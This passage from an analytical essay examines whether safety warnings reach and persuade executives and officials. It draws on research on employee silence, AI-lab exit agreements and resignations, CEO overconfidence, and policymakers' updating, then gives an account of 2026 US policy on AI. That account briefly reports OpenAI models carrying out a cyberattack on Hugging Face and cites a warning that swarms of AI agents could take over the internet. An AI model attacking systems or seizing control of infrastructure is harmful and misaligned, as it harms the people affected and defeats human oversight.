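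Morrison's later review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), treats the decision to speak as depending largely on whether it is safe and whether it will do any good. Only the first judgement is clearly about fear of the powerful. The second depends on what happened to earlier warnings, so low uptake can cause silence as well as result from it. If a leader dismisses three warnings, staff may not bother to report a fourth problem, and the leader can then truthfully say that nobody raised it.

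People in interviews like these may prefer to remember their silence as forced on them. A field study at a global consulting firm, *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), came closer to observing people withhold concerns. Employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and then described a substantial problem with it. Even in the AI interviews, employees softened their concerns and avoided assigning blame.

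An executive who saw only the ratings would have missed those problems. The same could happen at an AI company that asks each team to mark a launch green, amber or red, because a tester with serious reservations may still choose green and explain those reservations only if asked.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The best-known dispute about silence in AI companies was over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Until 2024, departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2m, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy.

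In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also asked for an escalation channel, a way to take a warning past an immediate manager to a higher or outside body. It would let staff write anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

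A similar argument is under way at Google DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that dozens of employees had joined a discussion of the non-disparagement clause in their contracts. One employee called the clause an attempt "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires.

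These clauses mainly restrict what people say outside the company. Someone who has signed one can still tell the chief executive that a model is dangerous, so the clauses are weak evidence that warnings fail to reach the top. They may still matter indirectly, because a manager has less reason to take an internal complaint seriously if the person making it can't take it outside the company, and because outsiders learn less about complaints that managers suppressed.

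### Resignations and anonymous sources

In February 2026, several prominent people left AI companies within days of each other. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described some of them as researchers responsible for safety guardrails. CNN's account shows a more mixed picture than the wave of ignored warnings that the departures together suggest.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plans for advertising. Hitzig argued that users had confided in ChatGPT about their health and relationships, and that the company had no means of preventing the technology from manipulating them. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values govern actions, but named no decision the company should have changed. Anthropic replied that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of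 its broader safeguards. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left without making their reasons clear, and Musk said a reorganisation had required parting with some people.

CNN also covered OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company draws a lesson from this uncertainty. Colleagues may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

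Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and they sometimes know exactly what management heard. But their accounts are poor evidence of how often warnings fail, because employees whose warnings led to a change have little reason to resign in public. Management may also hear fewer warnings after the most worried staff leave.

Anonymous interviews with current staff avoid part of this problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees at frontier AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

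That is the most direct evidence on the question from inside AI companies, and it comes from too many sources to be explained by one person's grudge. It is less clear why executives would be out of touch. They may not be told about the worst results, they may hear about them and give them too little weight, or they may have seen the same results as staff and disagree. Staff also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That concern is about incentives, and it could be right even if every executive fully understood the risks.

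Some of the article's own evidence shows that general alarm about AI has reached the top of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had said in public that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The models in question were still unreleased. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A tester's finding about one model's behaviour might still not reach executives, and interviews about their attitudes can't settle whether that happens.

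Two dozen sources also don't show what most employees think. The companies employ thousands of people, and those who agree to talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than the rest.

### What surveys of AI staff can add

A survey could in principle give the missing proportion. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

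The 82% figure deserves little weight. It comes from a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so keeping quiet about an inflated sales claim counted the same as keeping quiet about a dangerous model. Someone who had spoken up 20 times and stayed silent once would still count towards the 82%. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found almost the same proportion, 85%, among employees in general more than 20 years ago. The questions differed, but the similarity suggests that occasional silence is normal at work, not specific to AI.

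The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. They could readily identify risks in the systems they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. If frontier developers are similar, better training in spotting danger would do little to increase uptake of warnings.

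The main source on whether staff know and trust their company's reporting routes is the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who want to report concerns about AI companies. Its *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025) says that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

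AIWI does not say how many people said such things, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are likely to be unusually worried or distrustful. It is also a campaign group. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article about Kokotajlo and has argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-regulation, so these sources are less independent of each other than they may appear.

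The same campaign cites a more reassuring figure. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. This shows that people who report externally have usually tried internal channels first, but the figure excludes employees who told nobody, since they never receive awards.

### Why nobody can count the silence

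Public reports also don't show what share of concerns reaches management. Suppose employees at each of two companies have 50 serious concerns in a year. At the first company they raise 45 with management, and at the second they raise five. If two concerns from each company reach the press, the companies look identical to an outsider. The second might even look better if its staff were too frightened to talk to reporters. A rise in public warnings could mean that the risks have grown, that managers have stopped listening, or that staff feel safer speaking out.

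Internal records would help show whether warnings reach the top, but companies have published little. When Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* covered AIWI's campaign, OpenAI was the only major developer that had published its whistleblowing policy. It had not committed to publishing figures on how often staff used its reporting channels or what happened to their reports. Even those figures would omit anyone who never filed a report.

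AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey covers concerns, barriers to raising them and the available channels, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Because participation is voluntary, the results may describe the barriers better than they measure how common it is for staff to stay silent.

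Companies could test more directly whether warnings soften on the way up by having testers record their estimate of the risk before their managers see it. A board could then compare that estimate with the one in the memo that reached the chief executive. A much lower estimate in the memo would show that the warning had weakened. If the estimates matched and the company released the model anyway, the reason would have to be the decision-makers' judgement, their incentives or the strength of the warning.

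## Field data on chief executives and founders

Few chief executives will take part in laboratory experiments, and few companies let outsiders read their internal warnings. Researchers who study real executives therefore rely mostly on surveys and public records, such as share dealings, job titles, acquisitions and product recalls. These executives hold structural power and make decisions with real consequences, so the objections to power priming do not apply. But researchers can seldom see whether anyone warned against a decision, so they have to infer from executives' actions how they treat advice.

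### Overconfidence inferred from stock options

The most widely used measure of overconfidence in chief executives is based on how they handle their own stock options. An option is a right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day the company grants it. Most last ten years, and the executive can use them after four. Chief executives can't sell these options or legally bet against their own company's shares to offset the risk. Their pay and reputation already depend on the company, so once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious person would use the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

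Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they had at least once kept an option into its final year when the shares were worth at least 40% more than the exercise price. For example, an executive who could buy shares at $100 would be classed as overconfident for still waiting when they traded at $140 with a year left.

Among 394 large US companies between 1980 and 1994, overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16.3% of their years in charge, compared with 10.6% for other chief executives. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher. Investors also reacted worse to their deals. The buyer's shares fell an average of 0.90% in the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% under other chief executives.

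Acquisitions have little to do with safety, but this research helps to separate overconfidence from incentives. An executive who buys companies for prestige, knowing that shareholders will lose, has every reason to cash in options early. The executives in the overconfident group kept their own money in the company and typically ended up poorer than if they had diversified, so they were probably not acting on inside information either. Similarly, an AI company founder with a fortune at stake might take a serious risk in the sincere belief that nothing will go wrong.

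The option measure captures optimism about the company's future, which differs a little from excessive certainty in one's own judgement. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with two measures based on profit forecasts. Executives whose forecasts were too high had many of the same personality traits as those who held options too long. Executives who forecast a single figure instead of a range, which suggests excessive certainty, did not. The option studies are mainly about optimists, who in the earlier example of a risky launch would start from a lower estimate of the danger. Someone who was too certain would move less towards the safety team's estimate.

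### Whether overconfident executives listen

These executives' optimism matters more if they don't listen to people who disagree with them. Kaplan and colleagues had unusually good data on this because a consulting firm had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior management jobs, for about four hours each, and graded their personal characteristics. Sixty-seven of the candidates later ran public companies. Among them, those classed as overconfident by the option measure had received lower grades for listening and openness to criticism.

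Only nine of the 67 were overconfident by this measure, and some may have kept their options for other reasons, such as postponing tax or obeying a board rule. The nine had also received lower grades for analytical skill, organisation and work ethic. When the researchers reduced the grades to four broad factors, the overconfident group scored significantly lower only on general ability. It did not differ significantly on the factor that contrasts interpersonal skills, including listening, with getting things done. The nine may have been weaker candidates in general, with no particular difficulty in taking criticism.

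Most of the interviews took place before the candidate became a chief executive, so the job itself can't explain the low grades for listening. This supports the idea that companies select people who listen poorly, although many candidates had probably held senior posts already and may have picked up the habit there.

### Flattery and bad news

Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people around chief executives can also make them more overconfident. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) analysed survey responses from 451 chief executives of US companies with more than $100m in sales. It also surveyed 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with chief executives in the survey. On average, these directors and managers admitted that in the past year they had exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy 3.6 times and overstated their agreement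 3.3 times.

The researchers measured overconfidence as the gap between how chief executives rated their own judgement and leadership and how others rated them. Chief executives with high social status, measured by outside board seats, elite education and club memberships, received more flattery. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy when their company was doing badly. The correlations were modest, at 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.26 between overconfidence and later changes in strategy.

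Park and colleagues checked whether flattered executives might have kept a failing strategy because nobody told them it was failing. They asked both the chief executives and the people around them how often the executives were told bad news about results, competitors and other threats to the strategy. The amount of bad news did not correlate significantly with the amount of flattery. This suggests that flattered executives heard the bad news and discounted it, so the survey is unusually useful for distinguishing executives who discount advice from advisers who stay silent. But it measured how often people delivered bad news, not how bluntly, and people who exaggerate praise may also soften criticism.

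Companies that changed strategy less after poor results went on to perform worse, so persisting seems to have been a mistake on average. Some chief executives also lost their jobs because of it. At poorly performing companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery made the chief executive 64% more likely to be dismissed eventually, a risk that a founder who controls the votes does not face.

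Most of the potential flatterers did not report to the chief executive, and many worked for other companies. Outsiders could therefore make an AI company's chief executive overconfident even if the staff were candid. Asking a wider range of people might help. Park and colleagues cite *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003) as evidence that chief executives who sought advice from beyond their friends were more likely to change strategy after poor results. However, executives who already have doubts may be more likely to seek wider advice.

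### Power and extreme results

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, measured power directly. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were its only executive on the board, or held several top titles at once. They expected powerful chief executives to produce more variable results because people's errors partly cancel out when they share a decision, and a powerful chief executive is more likely to decide alone. This explanation does not depend on psychology.

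They tested this on 336 large US companies between 1992 and 1999. Monthly share returns varied about 22% more at companies run by a founder. The other two measures had weaker effects on share returns, but all three were associated with more variable profits over time. In industries that leave managers little discretion, such as oil refining, power made almost no difference to the variability of share returns, as we would expect if power works through executives' decisions. Frontier AI companies, whose executives have wide discretion over what to build and when to release it, probably resemble the industries where power mattered.

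Shareholders may not mind variable results, because good surprises compensate for bad ones. Founders' companies also had higher average profits and market values in this sample. For safety, the bad surprises matter more. If results were normally distributed, a 22% wider spread would raise the chance of falling more than two of the original standard deviations below average from 2.3% to 5.1%. The chance of falling more than three below would rise about fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.7%. Share returns differ from accidents and don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so these figures only illustrate how a moderate increase in variability can make rare disasters much more likely.

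Adams and colleagues base their prediction on a theory by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. The theory also implies that a group is more likely than a single decision-maker to reject projects, good and bad, if several members have to approve them. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of persuading any one executive. If a single executive decides, the chance of a delay is 30%. If three executives must all approve a release, and each judges independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 66%. But if all three must agree to delay, the chance of a delay falls to 3%. Taking power away from a chief executive could therefore raise or lower uptake, depending on whether releasing or delaying requires agreement.

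Cause and effect are hard to establish because founders tend to run young companies in volatile industries. Adams and colleagues controlled for age, size and industry, and concluded after further tests that the results were consistent with power causing the variability. But in about 80% of cases, a company's scores on the three measures of power stayed the same from one year to the next, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different companies rather than from observing a chief executive gain power.

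### Founders, and why boards might want bold leaders

Founders differ from hired managers in personality as well as power. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in earnings calls, and the researchers also found evidence of overconfidence in founders' profit forecasts and handling of stock options. Salesmanship may account for the optimistic tweets, but it doesn't explain holding an option too long.

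*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese chief executives, found that companies run by founders took more risks than those run by hired managers, and attributed this to overconfidence. The difference was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board. If extra power made founders more overconfident, we might expect a larger difference. The result fits better with the idea that overconfident people are more likely to start companies, unless chairing the board makes hired managers bolder too.

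Boards may also choose bold people because they want bold companies. Malmendier and Tate partly addressed this by comparing successive chief executives of the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option into its final year and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options that long and made four acquisitions in the next 11 years. The link between late use of options and acquisitions remained when the researchers used only differences within companies. Permanent differences between companies therefore can't explain it, but a board that had decided to expand might still have picked someone like Mark to do it.

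Such a board might have chosen well. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), cited by Kaplan and colleagues, found that companies with overconfident chief executives won more patents and achieved more with a given research budget, though only in innovative industries. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that an investor who held shares in founder-led US companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a market benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after controlling for other characteristics of the companies and their leaders. But several studies listed in Fitzgerald's *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) found that founders' companies did worse, perhaps because founders manage less well or are hard to remove.

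This is a serious argument against treating overconfidence only as a defect, especially in an industry as innovative as AI. But patents and share returns measure benefits to the company and its investors, so a board that hires an overconfident founder could benefit shareholders and still leave everyone else worse off.

### Option pay and product recalls

Product recalls are closer to AI safety than acquisitions are, because they concern products that may harm customers. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) argued that stock options make chief executives less careful. If the share price rises to $150, exercising an option to buy at $100 earns its holder $50. If the price falls, exercising it earns nothing, whether the price is $90 or $50. *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, a *New York Times* column about the research, called this a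 "heads-I-win, tails-I-barely-lose arrangement".

Boards often want this effect. They use options to offset the caution of executives who could lose their income, reputation and job if a risky project failed, according to an article for the researchers' university (Gilroy, 2015). Wowak and colleagues found that companies where options made up more of the chief executive's pay were later more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls.

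This looks like an effect of commercial incentives, but overconfidence may also contribute. Kaplan and colleagues cite research showing that overconfident chief executives are more likely to receive pay that relies on options, perhaps because they overvalue options. High option pay could therefore partly reflect a chief executive's overconfidence.

The link between option pay and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to a summary of the research by Wowak and colleagues. Both groups would usually count as more powerful, so the safety record of more powerful chief executives depended less on this incentive. This does not show that their products were safer. Many founders own large blocks of shares and lose money when the price falls, which may explain the weaker link.

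Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of how companies treat warnings. A recall may mean that managers ignored an engineer who found the fault before launch, or that they acted quickly when customers began to complain. A company that dismissed every complaint might have fewer recalls than a careful competitor. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know who reported the fault, when, and how strong the evidence was. The research on acquisitions has a similar gap, because it doesn't show whether the finance director argued against the deal or recommended it.

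### Who controls the AI companies

Many of the people who run frontier AI companies are founders, but some would be easier to overrule or dismiss than others. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's co-founder, chief executive and chair, and controls about 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin also hold ten-vote shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, and together had about half of its votes in 2025. However, they have handed the chief executive's job to a hired manager.

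Altman co-founded OpenAI but does not hold a controlling block of votes. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. Amodei co-founded Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic announced a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and would gain the right to elect a majority of the company's board.

Adams and colleagues' founder measure would group Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei together. Yet Zuckerberg could override a warning that every other director supported and still keep his job, while Altman and Amodei depend more on boards they do not control through their own shares. Formal rights can also misrepresent structural power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

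## How officials respond to expert evidence and to AI warnings

A founder with voting control can override one company's directors, but a government can delay every company's releases. Comparing senior officials with executives also helps separate the effect of power from that of commercial incentives, because most officials do not profit directly from the products they oversee. However, officials have other incentives, such as winning elections and protecting national prestige, that could also explain how they respond to warnings.

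### Mayors who acted on research

The best evidence that powerful people can respond well to experts comes from Brazil, where elected mayors personally decide much of local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments there. In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. To learn what a study had found, they were willing to give up, on average, about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Those who saw the results moved their estimates closer to the study's findings, and did so more when the study was larger, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

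The second experiment measured uptake directly. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities with uninvited mayors were sending reminder letters. Attending the talk raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised that probability by about four points.

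These mayors had structural power, and some changed a real policy because of evidence. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so electoral incentives do not seem to explain the adoption. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and the talk came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Acting on a warning about an AI model requires an official to give something up, often on the word of people whose motives the official doubts. The experiment also had no comparison group of less powerful people, so it can't show whether power made the mayors more or less receptive.

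### Certainty and good news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared government policymakers, researchers and aid agency staff. They surveyed 400 people, about a fifth of them policymakers, mostly at development-bank workshops and headquarters. Each person estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, assigning probabilities to the possible answers to show how sure they were. They then saw hypothetical new results and gave a revised estimate.

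The policymakers expected larger benefits than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Greater certainty should make people move less, even if they handle evidence perfectly. For a new result on the same programme, the correct weight is:

weight on new result = variance of one's own estimate ÷ (variance of one's own estimate + variance of the new result)

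Suppose a study's estimate has a standard deviation of two percentage points. An official whose own estimate is equally uncertain should give the study a weight of 0.5. An official who is twice as sure, with a standard deviation of one point, should give it a weight of only 0.2. If that extra certainty is unwarranted, the official will underreact to the study despite updating correctly.

In the experiment, however, the policymakers shifted their views towards new results at least as much as the other professionals did. Their overconfidence showed more in their initial views than in how they responded to the results.

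Whether the news was good mattered more. The odds that a person gave the new results more than half the weight were about twice as high when the results were better than the person had expected as when they were worse. Policymakers behaved as if results were 0.52 percentage points better than they were, compared with 0.18 for researchers, but the sample included so few policymakers that this difference was not statistically significant.

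A safety warning is bad news for an official who has promised growth from AI, so this bias would reduce uptake. But Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though with limited precision. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's sample were also mid-level staff, whereas most of the Brazilians were mayors. Vivalt and Coville note that more senior people often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from staff like these. A minister may therefore receive evidence that someone else has already read too optimistically.

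### Facts that conflict with politics

Officials may find evidence harder to accept when it challenges their political views. Christensen and Moynihan, who study how politicians use information, describe people's tendency to play down evidence that does not support the conclusion they want to reach. Experiments with 954 Danish city councillors show how strong this tendency can be. The councillors saw made-up figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. They needed to do some arithmetic to work out the satisfaction rates, which were 84% and 75%.

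When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no difference. When the schools were labelled "public" and "private", councillors' accuracy depended on their views. In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84% to 98% of councillors whose views the figures most supported answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures most contradicted.

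Showing councillors more evidence did not close the gap between the two camps. In a third experiment, in the version where the private provider did better, the gap grew from 28 to 50 percentage points when councillors saw five sets of figures instead of one. The extra figures mainly helped councillors who already liked the answer. The growth was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, so the experiment does not firmly show that extra evidence widened the gap.

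A sample of ordinary Danes showed a bias of about the same size, so holding office did not seem to create it. But Danish councillors share power with colleagues, and few are full-time politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested more powerful politicians from the national parliaments of Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone to common errors as citizens. The clearest difference concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. According to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, the 382 members who completed that part supported extending a programme with sunk costs far more than citizens did, and larger losses did not deter them. A government that has staked its economic record on an AI building boom might be similarly reluctant to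 slow down.

It is unclear whether serving in parliament makes people this way. *Electoral confidence, overconfidence and risky behavior* (2019) links overconfidence about re-election to willingness to take risks among members of the same three parliaments, but people who overrate their chances may also be more likely to run for office. *In a League of Their Own* notes that research is divided on whether politicians judge differently from other people. These studies mainly compare politicians with citizens, or officials with researchers. None compares senior and junior officials facing the same warning, which would bear most directly on the effect of power.

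### Why warning and response are separate problems

Scholars of military intelligence have long studied how senior officials react to warnings. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who received the analysis made most of the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures. Analysts made some, and the people who collected the information made few. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), Betts added that countries hit by surprise attacks usually had some warning but responded too late.

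Researchers therefore treat warning and response as separate problems. A leader can believe a warning and still hesitate, because mobilising an army is expensive and may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Alexander George and Jane Holl also argued in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) that accepting a warning may force leaders into decisions they would rather avoid. This gives leaders a reason to doubt the warning, and better intelligence alone will not remove that reason.

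False alarms make officials less likely to act on later warnings. In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel partly mobilised at considerable cost, but no attack came. Israel's military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, so its reputation rose. When similar signs appeared in the autumn, military intelligence again thought war unlikely, and the government ordered a large-scale call-up only on the morning of the attack, 6 October.

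It is hard to learn the right lesson from an episode like the one that spring, because the warning may have been wrong or the mobilisation may have deterred Egypt. AI companies and regulators face the same difficulty. If a model causes no harm after a delay and extra safeguards, they cannot tell from that outcome whether the precautions worked or the model was safe all along. Warning more often has drawbacks too. Betts argued that routine worst-case warnings are costly to act on and soon lose credibility.

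Most of this evidence comes from histories of disasters. When leaders heed a warning and prevent an attack, they leave far fewer records, so we can learn from these histories how responses fail but not how often.

### The American government in 2026

The clearest reported case of uptake by the US government came in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns, according to The Information. Altman told staff that the model would first go to a small group of partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". A general release might follow a couple of weeks later if all went well.

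In this case, officials with structural power changed the terms of a release, but it is less clear whose warning they were acting on. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities, so the government had a recent example of the danger. The government had also just been through a tense dispute with Anthropic, and The Information described confusion in the industry about what officials wanted to review.

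In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Altman and Musk publicly agreed that development should slow. The next day, President Trump publicly dismissed the case for restraint, blaming such talk on unnamed "negative forces" and saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

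On 14 September, Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he compared the fears to warnings about climate change in another post.

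This case does not clearly show power producing overconfidence. The remark about a smart president fits that explanation, and so does Basu's (2026) observation in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump saw the warnings as an elite class of experts telling him no. Tost and colleagues' theory predicts that powerful people will treat experts as rivals. But people write social media posts for an audience, so the posts are poor evidence of how much weight they give to advice in private. Basu also lists motives that would apply to a president of any temperament, including a booming stock market, huge investment in data centres and a race with China.

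Trump's posts also attacked the general idea that AI will destroy humanity, which is easier to dismiss than a safety team's findings. Amodei's forecast was more specific, but it was about the pace of a whole industry, not a single release that officials could approve or stop. An official could reject that forecast and still act on a test result showing that a particular model can hack into power stations.

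The dispute was partly about whether to trust the people giving the warnings. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. People usually infer that a warning is more believable if it goes against the speaker's interests. His AI adviser, David Sacks, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated campaign linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. If regulation would protect the leading companies from free rivals, their warnings go against their interests less than they appear to. That is a reasonable ground for discounting what chief executives say, but much less so for discounting findings that outside testers can reproduce.

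On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It followed a meeting the previous week with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The consultation might later lead to safeguards, but it does not yet count as uptake of safety warnings.

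In early November, Trump shifted his position and said he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if by guardrails he meant light or voluntary measures, but he did not commit the government to a particular safeguard on either occasion.

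### How Britain responded

Britain is a useful comparison because its government changed course quickly and publicly. In March 2023, it published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and promised to support innovation. In May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. By November, Sunak had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up a public institute to test frontier models.

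No major AI accident had happened in those months, so warnings from scientists and company leaders are a plausible cause. Sunak, unlike Trump, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech that October, but added that experts disagreed and that people should not lose sleep over it. The response was also politically easy. It gave Britain a prominent role in a new field, and Sunak said in the same speech that the government would not "rush to regulate". Companies agreed to government testing voluntarily, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

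Public statements are therefore a poor guide to uptake. Sunak took the gravest warnings seriously, but the institution he created had no veto. Trump's administration intervened more strongly, deciding which customers could use a new model three months before he called those warnings a hoax.

### What moved the officials?

Concern about the hacking abilities of new models is the most likely reason for the June request, since security was the reported ground for it and Mythos had prompted the same concern two months earlier. The Hugging Face attack can't have been the cause, because it happened a month after the request. The attack and the warnings that followed didn't make Trump more cautious in September, at least in public.

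The October task force is easier to connect to the companies' lobbying, because it came within days of their meeting with Trump. But its stated aim was to keep America ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The executives may have persuaded Trump that the risks were real, or only that the subject needed someone in charge.

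Public opinion may have mattered too. In September, before the congressional elections on 3 November, ABC News reported that AI had become a political liability. But Trump made the remarks about guardrails just after the vote, too late to win over worried voters in that election, though the results themselves could have changed his mind.

Rivalry with China appears in almost every statement. Trump cited it in September when dismissing calls for a slowdown and in November when accepting guardrails. Before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Because the rivalry was a constant concern, it can't explain why his tone changed, but it may explain why the changes were small. His government was willing to restrict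 AI when the restrictions applied to China. Days before the November speech, it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

Blocked warnings don't convincingly explain the president's general position, because Trump met Altman the week before the "hoax" posts and the posts responded directly to the warnings. It is not known whether Trump had seen any test results. The public record is mostly speeches, posts and anonymous accounts of meetings, and it doesn't show what his advisers told him or how strongly they put it. White House records could help, but under American law the public can't request them until five years after a president leaves office, and a president can have confidential advice withheld for up to 12 years after leaving.

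## What accident inquiries found about ignored warnings

After a major accident, investigators can obtain records that outsiders seldom see, including internal memos, test data and testimony about who told whom. These records show what happened to particular warnings more directly than surveys or share dealings can. People who understood the danger had raised it before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, before the Fukushima nuclear accident and before the Titan submersible imploded. Titan is the only one of these cases in which the person with the most power clearly heard the full warning and rejected it.

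### Challenger

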